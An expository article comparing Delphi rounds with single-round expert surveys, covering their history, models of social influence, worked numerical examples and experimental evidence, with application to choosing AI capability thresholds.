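# Delphi rounds and single-round surveys for finding expert consensus, applied to AI capability thresholds

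## How Delphi rounds and single-round surveys work

Delphi studies and single-round surveys are two ways to collect expert opinion on questions that nobody can yet settle by measurement. In a single-round survey, each expert fills in a questionnaire once, without seeing the others' answers, and the researchers count or average the responses. A Delphi study has two or more rounds. Between rounds, the organisers send the experts an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and each expert may then keep or revise their own.

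Dayé (2018), in *How to train your oracle*, traces the Delphi method to the early 1950s, when logicians and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran experiments on how well groups of experts could predict. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave its purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". Reliability and consensus are separate aims, since a group may agree and still be wrong.

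Both methods now have a new subject: AI capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which an AI system needs further safeguards. Governments and AI companies want to set these thresholds in advance. Expert opinion is their main evidence for much of what they would need to know to choose them.

### The single-round survey

Survey organisers first decide who counts as an expert. A pollster can draw a random sample from a list of voters, but no such list exists of people who understand how an AI model might help someone make a pathogen. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) gives the example of asking which defences work best against social engineering, which means tricking staff into giving away access. A representative sample of employees would not help, because most of them don't know enough to answer. Organisers therefore choose people by their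 publications, job or reputation, and the results describe the views of those who reply.

The organisers then write the questions. Most agreement surveys consist of statements, such as "developers should report dangerous capabilities to the government", with a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The middle option is "neither agree nor disagree", and some questionnaires add a separate "don't know". Wording matters more in a single-round survey than in a Delphi, because there is no second round to correct it. If half the respondents take "dangerous capabilities" to mean weapons and the other half include fraud, the organisers may find out only from stray comments, or never. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, advise balanced wording and short definitions, without emotive terms or irrelevant detail. Their advice was written for Delphi organisers but suits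 surveys at least as well.

The experts then answer alone, often with room for a comment. After the deadline, the organisers can report the percentage who agree, or convert the scale to numbers from −2 to +2 and take the mean. The mean doesn't show how much the experts disagree. Ten experts who all choose the neutral answer score 0, and so do ten who split evenly between strong agreement and strong disagreement. For numerical estimates, organisers usually report the mean or the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Researchers call the mean or median of independent answers from people who never interact a "statistical group", and it is the proper comparison for a Delphi's final answer.

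A single-round survey is quick and can include hundreds of people, but an expert who has overlooked a fact never hears it from a colleague who knows it. For this reason, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* treats the one-off survey as the weak version of expert consultation, one that records opinions "without letting them meet each other". This argument is based on the survey's design, and experiments are needed to test whether sharing opinions improves them or only makes them more alike.

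### The Delphi study

According to Rowe and Wright, four features define a Delphi. Anonymity means panellists answer privately and do not know who gave which answer, so a senior or forceful colleague has less influence. Iteration means they answer the same questions again and can change their minds without losing face. Controlled feedback means the organisers show them statistics, reasons or both between rounds. Statistical aggregation means the group's answer is the mean or median of the final round, which counts every panellist and not just the most vocal.

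Recruiting a Delphi panel is like recruiting for a survey, except that the panel is usually smaller and its members have to commit to several rounds. Rowe and Wright suggest using between five and 20 experts whose different specialities together cover the whole problem. The evidence for that range is thin. It rests partly on a model in which averaging more people's judgements stops improving accuracy once the group reaches a certain size. Two experiments that compared panels of between three and 11 people found no clear differences in accuracy. Published panels sometimes have dozens or even hundreds of members.

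In the classical design, the first round has no fixed questions. Panellists say which issues matter, and the study's facilitator turns their replies into a structured questionnaire. Most studies skip this step and start with ready-made questions, which is simpler for everyone but can leave panellists answering questions they find unbalanced or irrelevant. OTexts' textbook account, *The Delphi method*, suggests a preliminary round in which the organisers gather information from the experts before setting the forecasting task.

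In the second round of the classical design, panellists give numbers, such as a date or a probability. The facilitator calculates the median and the quartiles, the two values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. The distance between the quartiles is the interquartile range, a common measure of spread.

In the third round, every panellist sees these figures and answers again. Anyone whose estimate falls outside the quartiles may also have to give reasons, which the facilitator passes on anonymously. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organisers invited these outliers to defend or reconsider their answers. The rule lets a lone dissenter with good information share it with the others, but it requires only dissenters to explain their answers. Rowe and Wright tentatively prefer to ask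 everyone for reasons, since two people can give the same number for quite different reasons.

The organisers decide when to stop. According to *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method*, a study continues until the answers are stable, the panel reaches consensus or a preset number of rounds is over. Rowe and Wright favour stopping when answers are stable, and think three structured rounds are generally enough. Some panellists drop out after each round (attrition), so long studies risk ending with a different group from the one that began. Rowe and Wright also think it would be a mistake to hold more rounds to try to force a consensus when panellists have solid grounds for disagreeing.

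The final answer is the average of the last round's answers, with every panellist counting equally, though Helmer-Hirschberg's version could also weight some opinions more heavily. RAND's organisers generally used the median. They expected some spread of opinion to remain at the end and did not try for unanimity.

A Delphi study by Campbell, which *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* recommends as a model, is typical in scale. Campbell consulted 20 information-security practitioners about social engineering over three rounds. Between rounds, Campbell condensed the items and returned them to the panel for a new rating. The panel ended with three priority problem areas and a set of countermeasures.

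A single-round survey is a Delphi that stops after its first structured round. Comparing the two methods therefore means examining how feedback and revision affect the answers collected in that round.

Delphi has several variants. The policy Delphi, which Turoff introduced in 1970, keeps the anonymous rounds but, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), is used to generate opposing views of a topic. In a real-time Delphi, which *BARD* (2020) describes as "roundless", panellists see the others' contributions as soon as they have given their own and can amend their answers straight away. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) has two rounds of private estimates with a discussion between them, and does not aim at consensus.

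### The first RAND experiment

In the early 1950s, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut US munitions output by a stated amount. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, but by the last questionnaire the range had narrowed to between 167 and 360.

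Between questionnaires, the experts learned what their colleagues thought, received new information about the problem, and had time to think again. Any of these could have changed their answers, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also cannot show whether 167 to 360 was closer to the truth than the first guesses, since the attack never took place.

RAND later tested the effects of new facts and group statistics separately. In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) had two groups answer 20 general-information questions, receive some form of feedback and then revise their answers if they wished. Feeding back individual percentiles did no better than giving the group's median and quartiles. Adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles produced a statistically significant increase in numerical accuracy, and respondents changed more of their answers. When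 the organisers of a Delphi supply facts during the process, any improvement may therefore owe as much to the facts as to the exchange of opinions.

### Thresholds for advanced AI

In AI policy, a threshold is a point set in advance above which a system needs additional safeguards. Types of threshold differ in what they measure. The definitions here follow *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a single-round survey of experts.

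A training compute threshold concerns the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and presumes that general-purpose models above it need stricter oversight.

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. One example is the point at which a model gives a person with basic scientific training substantial uplift in making a biological weapon. Uplift is how much more a person or group can achieve because they have access to an AI system. A developer whose model reached that point might have to tighten security and add filters before release. Schuett and colleagues included adequate safeguards in their definition of a capability threshold, but noted that the term can also refer to capability alone.

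A red line marks a capability that is unacceptable no matter what safeguards are in place. One candidate is self-replication, meaning that a system can make working copies of itself without human help.

A risk threshold concerns the probability and severity of harm. As a hypothetical example, a regulator might refuse any system with more than a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a thousand deaths.

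Compute is the easiest of these to measure but the weakest indicator of harm. People care about risk, but nobody can measure it directly. Developers can test a model's knowledge of biology, but the score does not show how much more likely an attack has become, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. Someone has to judge how a capability leads to harm. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) proposes using Delphi for such estimates, including how likely a model's release is to provoke particular actions by competitors. It also warns that expert forecasting is especially hard for unprecedented events, and that companies should not take the results at face value. Even a perfect risk estimate would not determine how much risk is tolerable, or for whose benefit.

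### Facts, forecasts and recommendations

Anyone who sets a capability threshold needs answers to three kinds of questions. Some are about present facts, such as whether a model helps a novice complete a certain laboratory procedure faster than a search engine does. An experiment could settle that, and expert opinion stands in until someone runs it. Others are forecasts, such as whether any model will be able to plan the whole procedure unaided by the end of 2028, and these can be checked when the date arrives. The third kind is about what ought to be done, such as whether a developer should halt training if its model can plan the procedure. Later events may make people regret the choice, but observation alone can't show which answer was right, because that also depends on how much weight one gives to safety, cost and the benefits forgone.

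Experts are not equally good at all of these. Rowe and Wright, drawing on earlier research, report that expert opinion is more useful for assessing current levels than for predicting change. Turoff designed a separate kind of Delphi for policy issues because, as *The Future of Space Activities and Preservation on Mars* (2023) reports, they have "only informed advocates and referees".

A single survey statement often combines different kinds of question. For example, two experts may disagree with the statement "companies should pause development once a model can design a pathogen" for different reasons. One may think such a model would add little to what a trained biologist can already do, while the other may think it very dangerous but expect a pause to achieve nothing. The first disagreement is about a fact and the second is about a forecast, but the results record both simply as disagreement.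 In a Delphi study, feedback that includes reasons could reveal the difference and let panellists respond to it. In a single-round survey, a comment box may reveal it to the organisers, but only after the respondents have finished.

### Consensus, convergence, stability and accuracy

Four terms for a good Delphi result are easy to confuse. Consensus means that agreement meets a stated rule, such as 75% of the panel agreeing. Convergence means that the spread of answers narrows from one round to the next, whether or not the panel reaches consensus. Stability means that answers hardly change between rounds, even if the experts still disagree. Accuracy means that answers are close to the true value, and nobody can assess it until that value is known.

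In a hypothetical panel, seven experts estimate how many of 100 test problems a new AI model will solve. The organisers will declare consensus if at least 75% of the estimates lie within ten problems of the median.

| Round | Estimates, lowest to highest | Median | Quartiles | Within ten of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60, 90 | 30 | 10 and 60 | 2 of 7 |
| 2 | 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 45, 90 | 30 | 20 and 45 | 4 of 7 |
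| 3 | 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 45, 90 | 30 | 20 and 45 | 4 of 7 |

The interquartile range halves between the first and second rounds, from 50 to 25, so the answers have converged. They don't change after that, so they are stable. Only four of the seven final estimates (57%) are within ten of the median, which is too few for consensus. If the organisers had allowed a distance of 15, six would have qualified, and the same answers would have counted as consensus.

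Suppose the model solves 70 problems. The median is off by 40 in every round, so the extra rounds did not make it more accurate. The expert who began at 60 was the closest of the seven, but has since come down to 45. With other numbers, the panel could just as well have moved towards the truth, and the organisers could not have told the difference from the spread of the answers.

A single-round survey can measure consensus and, once the outcome is known, accuracy, but measuring convergence or stability requires at least two rounds. Convergence is therefore a poor reason to prefer Delphi, especially because it is so common. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reported that in most of RAND's exercises, a wide initial spread of answers narrowed with each round.

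*Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* observes that people often treat expert consensus as a kind of evidence and use it alongside other data to make predictions and decisions. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* says a Delphi supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger". This may be too strict for facts and forecasts, since a good record of past panels matching known answers would be some reason to believe the next one. No such record can exist on whether a developer should halt training, so readers have to judge a panel's verdict by who took part, how much they agreed and what reasons they gave.

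## Why feedback narrows a group's answers, and when it improves them

Panellists who see the group's median or mean tend to move towards it, whether or not it is right, so the spread of answers narrows. A small example shows when this movement also makes the group's answer more accurate.

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that a novice with access to an AI model will complete a laboratory procedure. They answer 30%, 35%, 40%, 60% and 85%, so the mean is 50% and the median is 40%. A large trial will later establish the true success rate.

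### Error and variance

For any set of numerical answers, the squared error of the group's mean equals the average squared error of the individual answers minus their variance. The variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. With n answers x₁ to xₙ, a mean m and a true value T:

(m − T)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − T)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − m)²

*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives a proof that also covers weighted averages. Each expert's error is the distance from their answer to the group's mean plus the distance from that mean to the truth. Squaring the error gives the square of each part plus twice their product. Averaging over the group cancels the products, because the distances above the mean balance those below it. This leaves the variance of the answers plus the group's squared error.

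If the true success rate is 35%, the five experts are off by −5, 0, 5, 25 and 50 points. Their average squared error is 635 and the variance of their answers is 410. The difference is 225, or 15², because their mean answer of 50% is 15 points too high.

*Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that the identity guarantees only that the group's squared error is no greater than the average individual squared error. *The Delphi Method: An Experimental Study of Group Opinion* (Dalkey, 1969) points out a similar guarantee for the median, which is at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers. Both guarantees already apply to a single-round survey.

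A more varied group is not necessarily more accurate, even though the identity subtracts the variance, because the average individual error can rise along with the variance. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) calls it a basic mathematical error to conclude that more variance must mean more accuracy. In one of its examples, the variance more than triples and the group's squared error becomes more than 40 times larger.

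A fall in variance also does not show that a group has become more accurate. Organisers can calculate the variance after every round, but they need the true value to calculate the other two terms.

### Moving towards the median or the mean

Suppose the organisers send back one figure and every expert moves halfway towards it. If the figure is the median, the answers become 35, 37.5, 40, 50 and 62.5%, and their mean falls to 45%. If the figure is the mean, the answers become 40, 42.5, 45, 55 and 67.5%, and their mean stays at 50%. In both cases the range halves, from 55 points to 27.5. The variance falls to a quarter of its original value because it is measured in squared units.

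| | First answers | Halfway to the median | Halfway to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Variance | 410 | 102.5 | 102.5 |
| Truth 35%: group's squared error | 225 | 100 | 225 |
| Truth 35%: average individual squared error | 635 | 202.5 | 327.5 |
| Truth 60%: group's squared error | 100 | 225 | 100 |
| Truth 60%: average individual squared error | 510 | 327.5 | 202.5 |

If the experts move towards the median, their mean ends up five points closer to a truth of 35% but five points further from a truth of 60%. The move helps whenever the truth is below 47.5%, the midpoint between the old and new means. If they move towards the mean instead, the group's error stays the same wherever the truth lies. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reached a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model, in which influence through the group's average did not directly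 change the collective error.

The median and the mean differ here because the expert who said 85% pulls the mean upwards. If the first answers were symmetrical, the median and mean would be the same, and moving every answer halfway towards them would narrow the spread without changing either. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) likewise concluded in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* that the shape of the first answers helps determine whether influence improves a group's estimate.

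The experts' individual answers become more accurate on average in all four cases, even when the group's answer gets worse. If the truth is 60% and everyone moves towards the median, the average individual squared error falls from 510 to 327.5, while the group's rises from 100 to 225. Improvement in the experts' individual answers is therefore not evidence that the group's answer improved. The model in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* also predicts much larger gains for individuals than for the group.

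The result also depends on which average the organisers report. If the median is 40 and the mean is 50, the median stays at 40 when everyone moves halfway towards it but rises to 45 when everyone moves halfway towards the mean. As Dalkey noted, the median cannot change unless someone crosses it. Simple convergence towards the median therefore cannot explain an improvement in a Delphi that both feeds back and reports the median.

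### What happens over many rounds

DeGroot (1974) described a process in which people keep revising their answers in this way. Each person's new answer is a weighted average of everyone's current answers, including their own:

xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's answer in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j. No weight is negative, and each person's weights add up to one. If everyone gives some weight to everyone else, the answers approach a single figure, a weighted average of the first answers. Researchers call a person's weight in that average their social power.

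Suppose that in each round, each of the five experts moves to the average of their current answer and the group's mean. The expert who started at 85% is at first 35 points above the mean, then 17.5, then 8.75, and all five converge on 50%. If they use the group's median instead of its mean, they converge on 40%. The expert who started at 40% then has all the social power, only because their answer was in the middle. The equation does not include the true value, so the panel would reach the same consensus whatever the trial later showed.

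Real panels often stop short of agreement. In the model of Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, people remain partly attached to their first answer:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − θᵢ)[wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)] + θᵢxᵢ(0)

*Intransigence or compromise* (2026) describes θᵢ as a person's stubbornness. At 0 the person behaves as in DeGroot's model, and at 1 they never change their answer.

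If each expert gives half the weight to their first answer and half to the group's current mean, their answers after the first feedback are 40, 42.5, 45, 55 and 67.5%, as in DeGroot's version. The answers then stop changing, because the mean and the first answers are the same as before. The panel has converged and become stable with a range of 27.5 points. A two-round Delphi would produce identical data under the two models, and only a third round would show whether the experts were still converging or had stopped while they still disagreed.

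Stubbornness also gives people influence. If the expert at 85% never moves and the other four have no attachment to their first answers, all four eventually move to 85%. The equation gives the same result whether the expert knows something the others don't or has misread the question.

*Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (Razaq and Altafini, 2025) also considers a series of discussions, each starting from the opinions at the end of the last. People are then attached to their latest position rather than their original one, and the group gradually reaches consensus after all. This suggests that showing Delphi panellists their most recent answer could produce more convergence than showing them their first.

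### Who has to move

Dalkey divided panellists into holdouts, who keep their first answer, and swingers, who change it. The panel's mean lies between the two groups' means, so when the swingers move towards it, the panel's mean shifts towards the holdouts' mean. The panel's answer improves if the holdouts' mean was closer to the truth than the panel's original mean.

Suppose the experts at 30, 35 and 40% hold out, while those at 60 and 85% move halfway towards the mean of 50%. The two who moved are now at 55 and 67.5%, and the panel's mean is 45.5%. If the truth is 35%, the panel's error has fallen from 15 points to 10.5. If it is 60%, the error has risen from 10 points to 14.5. The same moves reduce the error in the first case because the experts who held out were more accurate on average than those who moved, which isn't true in the second case.

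There is some reason to expect this pattern, since people who know a subject have grounds for keeping their answer that people who are guessing lack. But a panel may contain nobody who knows the subject. Rowe and Wright give the example of asking people with no relevant knowledge for the diameter of Jupiter. These people may sensibly move towards the group's average, but that average only combines uninformed guesses. Dalkey also found that his account explained only part of the improvement in RAND's experiments. He suggested that panellists were also affected by a "pull of the true", which was weaker than the pull of the median.

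Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022), in *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks*, calculated how much more readily the less accurate experts should move towards other experts' answers. They treat Delphi as a DeGroot process in which a moderator controls who sees whose answers. They assume that experts' first answers are independent and correct on average, but that some experts' errors vary more than others'. If the moderator's arrangement favours nobody, an expert who moves half as readily as another ends up with twice the social power, which is the weight of their first answer in the group's final answer. The best arrangement gives each expert social power in inverse proportion to the variance of their errors.

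For example, suppose two experts' errors have variances of 100 and 200 (typical errors of 10 and about 14 points). The simple mean of their answers has an error variance of 75. Giving the more accurate expert two-thirds of the weight reduces it to about 67, the lowest possible. Giving that expert all the weight raises it to 100, because the other expert's information is lost. Giving two-thirds to the less accurate expert also raises it to 100.

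More accurate experts should therefore be less influenced by feedback, but not too much less. If all the experts are equally accurate, equal weights are already best, so feedback cannot improve on them. In this model, a single-round survey of such experts would do at least as well as a Delphi and cost less.

Bolger and Wright (2011) argue in *Improving the Delphi process* that Delphi improves a group's answers only if panellists further from the truth change their opinions more than those closer to it, and the general direction of change is towards the truth. They recommend giving panellists detailed reasons as feedback, since panellists need some indication of where the truth lies. They also warn that panellists may treat confidence as a sign of status, even though it is a poor guide to expertise. In these models, an overconfident expert who refuses to move gains as much influence as a well-informed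 one.

People also tend to give their own opinions too much weight, according to Bolger and Wright's review. In the five-expert example, if everyone did this equally and the feedback were the mean, the group's mean would stay the same and the answers would narrow around it more slowly. If some people are more stubborn than others, the effect on the group's accuracy depends on whether they are also more accurate. The more stubborn clinicians were more accurate in *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors*, but *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes frequent, confidently wrong answers that social influence made worse.

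### Errors that everyone shares

The assumption that experts are right on average is doubtful for a new technology, because they may all rely on the same few studies. Suppose a widely used test makes the laboratory procedure look 20 points easier than it is, and all five experts base their estimates on it. Each expert's first answer is then the true value plus the shared 20-point error and an individual error. In both DeGroot's model and Friedkin and Johnsen's, later answers are weighted averages of the first ones. Averaging can reduce the individual errors, but the shared error stays at 20 points after any number of rounds because the weights add up to one.

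If experts revise their estimates only by averaging them with one another's, the new estimates stay within the range of the first ones. For example, if the true success rate is 20%, experts whose first estimates ran from 30% to 85% cannot reach it this way.

Even partly shared errors limit how much a larger panel helps. If each expert's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error variance of the mean of n experts is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. With a typical individual error of 20 points, the mean of 20 experts has a typical error of about 4.5 points if errors are uncorrelated, and nearly 12 points if the correlation is 0.3. At that correlation, adding more experts could never bring the error below about 11 points. Razaq and Altafini show that when errors are correlated, the best weights can even be negative, meaning the group should move away from some people's answers.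 Ordinary averaging feedback does not let panellists find such weights.

Agreement can also make a shared error harder to notice. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) observes that combining similarly biased judgements reinforces the bias, and that the apparent consensus may make people more confident in the biased judgement. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) used expert judgements with known outcomes and found that agreement among experts did not predict how well their panel performed.

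A panel can correct a shared error only with information that its averages do not contain. If one panellist knows that the test is misleading and explains why, feedback that includes reasons can improve the group's answers more than the averaging models predict. If nobody on the panel knows, the organisers have to supply new evidence or recruit people who rely on different sources.

### Questions of value

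No trial can fully settle whether a developer should halt training once its model gives novices a 50% chance of completing the procedure, because the answer depends partly on a moral judgment. Without a true value T, the error terms in the identity have no meaning, and only the variance remains.

Dalkey proposed three tests of whether value judgements can be treated as estimates of a "correct" answer. First, individual judgements should not be arbitrary, so their distribution should have a reasonable shape. Second, answers should converge after feedback. Third, two very similar groups should reach similar judgements and move in the same direction. Convergence is a weak test, because a panel following DeGroot's model would converge on any question. Similar groups might also agree only because their members have similar backgrounds and interests.

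More rounds can still help by clarifying what a statement means, for instance when one panellist takes "halt" to mean a month's pause and another takes it to mean abandoning the model. They also let panellists exchange reasons. Someone who supported a halt may not have considered that the same model could help develop vaccines, and may change position once another panellist points this out.

Rounds can also pressure people to join the majority. Sackman (1975), in *Delphi Critique*, accused the method of producing "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Bolger and Wright concluded that some pressure towards consensus remains even in an anonymous Delphi. A panellist who learns that 80% of the others favour a halt may change their answer just to avoid being the exception.

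All three processes can narrow the answers by the same amount, so the final percentages do not show which one occurred. Organisers can learn more by asking panellists to explain each change. A panellist who writes "I thought this meant a permanent halt" has corrected a misunderstanding, but one who moves to the majority position without comment may have found the arguments convincing or may have given in.

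## Experiments on whether later rounds are more accurate

To test whether feedback makes a group more accurate, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the panellists don't, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. They can then score the group's answers before and after feedback. In most of these experiments, the later answer was somewhat more accurate. How much of that improvement researchers can attribute to feedback depends on what they compared the later answer with.

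### Three possible comparisons

Suppose one group estimates a set of percentages once, as in a single-round survey, and its average is off by 20 points. A Delphi panel answers the same questions, and its average is off by 18 points in the first round and by 15 after feedback. A third group answers twice without feedback, and its error falls from 18 points to 16. How much better the Delphi panel's final answer looks depends on the comparison. Its error is 5 points lower than the single-round survey's, 3 points lower than in its own first round, and 1 point lower than the third group's final error.

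| Delphi's final answer compared with | Gain in this example | What the gain shows |
|---|---|---|
| A separate single-round group | 5 points | Whether an organiser gets a better answer from a Delphi than from a survey |
| The same panel's first round | 3 points | Whether the panel improved between rounds, for whatever reason |
| People who answer twice without feedback | 1 point | Whether feedback helped beyond giving people time to think again |

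Rowe and Wright think a Delphi panel's own first round may be a better benchmark than a separate group's survey answers. One group may happen to know more than the other, and in small groups that difference could easily outweigh the effect of the method. However, comparing a panel with its own first round misses a possible benefit of Delphi that a comparison with a separate group would include. Rowe and Wright suggest that panellists may think harder in the first round than ordinary survey respondents do, because they know others will see their answers.

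### RAND's experiments with students

In 1968, Dalkey and colleagues at RAND ran a series of experiments with students, most of them from the University of California, Los Angeles. Groups of 11 to 30 students usually answered 20 almanac-type questions, such as the number of suicides in the United States in 1967. Dalkey wanted questions the students could not answer from memory but could estimate from other things they knew. Between rounds, the students saw the median and quartiles of their group's answers. The researchers used the median as the group's answer.

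Across 220 questions, the second-round median was more accurate than the first on 89, the same on 80 and less accurate on 51. The median improved on 64% of the questions where it changed, the figure Dalkey stressed, but on only 40% of all questions. Each of the 11 groups had at least as many improvements as declines. A split as uneven as 89 to 51 would be rare if the median were as likely to get worse as to improve.

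Accuracy improved only slightly after feedback, and Dalkey noted that it improved much less than the spread of answers narrowed. In the first round, the average error rose roughly in proportion to the spread, so a narrow spread was some evidence that the median was accurate. After feedback, the error was larger relative to the spread, and Dalkey concluded that the groups had converged too much.

Groups whose first median was far from the truth improved most, while those that started very close to it tended to get worse. Some of this is unavoidable, because a nearly correct median has little room to improve. Dalkey suggested skipping the second round on questions where the first answer was already good, if organisers could identify those questions.

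All of these figures compare the students with themselves, so the improvement could have come from thinking again. Two experiments tested this possibility. In one, a group answered the same 20 questions again after 24 hours without feedback, and its medians improved on nine and worsened on nine. A control group that saw the median and quartiles improved on eight and worsened on five. In the other, students answered again after half an hour without feedback, and their medians improved on four questions and worsened on seven.

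Dalkey took this as evidence that feedback helped and that thinking again did not, but the results are less clear. Both groups without feedback received it in a third round. The half-hour group then improved on nine questions and worsened on five, but the 24-hour group improved on six and worsened on six. With only 20 questions per group, such differences could easily arise by chance.

Dalkey also tried giving the students reasons for answers as well as statistics. In one experiment, students whose second answers fell outside the first-round quartiles wrote down their reasons, and the organisers passed on a summary. Their group improved no more than a control group that received only the median and quartiles. In another experiment, which had no such control group, answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse in later rounds, when students were also reading reasons. Dalkey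 thought that "piling opinion on opinion" might quickly bring diminishing returns and that new facts might work better, as RAND's 1970 experiment later showed.

The best result in the series came when 30 students each gave a low, middle and high estimate. The median of the middle estimates improved on ten questions and worsened on only one, but this experiment had no control group either.

### The tally of published experiments

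Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the published experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Sixteen of them compared a Delphi's final answer with a statistical group or with the panel's first round. The final Delphi answer was more accurate in 12, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Their 2001 chapter lists the results in more detail.

| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Delphi significantly more accurate | 5 |
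| Delphi more accurate on most questions, or by a margin that was not significant | 5 |
| Delphi more accurate only under some conditions | 2 |
| No substantial difference | 2 |
| Delphi less accurate | 2 |

The evidence is weaker than the tally of 12 to two suggests. Only five of the 12 favourable studies reported a significant improvement, and two of those, both by Erffmeyer and colleagues, may have used the same data. The tally also counts every study equally, regardless of the size of the study or the gain. Still, if later rounds typically made no difference, the split should have been closer to even, unless researchers left many disappointing results unpublished.

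The score combines two of the comparisons described above, so it doesn't separate Delphi's advantage over a separate survey from its advantage over its own first round. Gustafson and colleagues (1973) made both comparisons and found that Delphi groups ended up less accurate than in their own first round on seven of eight items, and less accurate than separate statistical groups on six of eight. Boje and Murnighan (1982) found that Delphi panels became less accurate over the rounds on three of four items.

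Some of the mixed results suggest that feedback may help more when panellists know the subject and have different information to share. Jolson and Rossow (1971) gave almanac questions to staff of a computing company and to naval personnel. Over the rounds, each panel became more accurate on questions in its own field and less accurate on questions outside it. Riggs (1983) asked students to predict the points difference in college football games, and Delphi improved their forecasts more for a game they knew a lot about than for one they knew little about. In Sniezek (1990), one of the two studies that found a tie, all the panellists had the same information, so they had nothing to learn from one another.

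Parenté and colleagues (1984) found that a panel became more accurate over the rounds at predicting when an event would happen, but not at predicting whether it would. If that held for AI, a Delphi would be more useful for estimating when a capability that everyone expects will appear than for judging whether a doubtful one will appear at all. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single study.

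Delphi compares less favourably with asking people repeatedly without feedback. According to Rowe and Wright, experiments by Boje and Murnighan and by Parenté and colleagues suggest that feedback was unnecessary or even harmful. Much of Delphi's apparent effect may therefore come from asking people twice, although RAND's students did not benefit from that.

Rowe and Wright blame the quality of the feedback. Most experimenters sent back only a mean or a median, so panellists learned where the others stood but not why. In their own experiment, published in 1996, some participants received no feedback, some received means and medians, and some received reasons without any averages. Accuracy improved most in the group that received reasons. Its members were less inclined than the others to change their forecasts, but the changes they made tended to be towards the truth. The other two groups made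 larger changes that did not tend to bring them closer to it.

This contradicts Dalkey's result. The difference may be because Dalkey's students received reasons alongside the median and quartiles, and only from people with outlying answers, while Rowe and Wright's participants had no average to move towards. That can't be the whole explanation, because Best (1974) found that medians with reasons led to more accurate judgements than medians alone. The quality of the reasons probably matters as well, since students guessing the number of telephones in Africa have little useful information to give each other.

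Researchers also disagree about how many rounds to hold. Brockhoff (1975) found that accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, while Erffmeyer and colleagues (1986) found that it rose until the fourth and then levelled off. Neither result supports holding more than four rounds.

### Meetings, nominal groups and prediction markets

Researchers have also compared Delphi with face-to-face discussion, because many organisations would otherwise hold a meeting. These comparisons do not show whether Delphi beats a survey, since Delphi could outperform a meeting simply by avoiding the harm that meetings do to accuracy.

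In the first of RAND's two experiments comparing discussion with questionnaires, ten graduate students formed two groups, which took turns discussing questions and answering them by questionnaire. The questionnaire groups were more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion groups on seven, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second, 23 people went through a two-round Delphi, in which the median improved on eight questions and worsened on four. They then discussed the questions in small groups and answered again, and the median improved on nine and worsened on eight. Dalkey concluded that discussion usually makes a group's estimates worse, but these results show only that it didn't help much.

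Dalkey also cites a doctoral dissertation in which graduate students, some with business experience, forecast 16 economic indices. The comparison groups could use any method and talk freely. After four rounds, the Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13 indices, and the comparison groups' forecasts were more accurate on two. This result favored Delphi much more clearly than RAND's did, and it is one of the few that involved real forecasts.

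In Rowe and Wright's review, Delphi outperformed meetings in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) removed two papers that did not measure accuracy on numerical questions, which left three studies favoring Delphi, one favoring meetings and two ties. It also reports that Woudenberg's 1991 critical evaluation of Delphi found the method only slightly better than unstructured discussion.

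Graefe and Armstrong's own experiment is the most informative of those on meetings, because it shows separately what averaging and interaction contributed. They randomly assigned 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, most with four to six members, and had 11 groups use each of four methods. All of them estimated ten percentages. For example, they were told that 4.1% of Americans were 65 or older in 1900 and had to estimate the figure for 2000. The most accurate groups won small cash prizes, as did the best individual traders in the markets.

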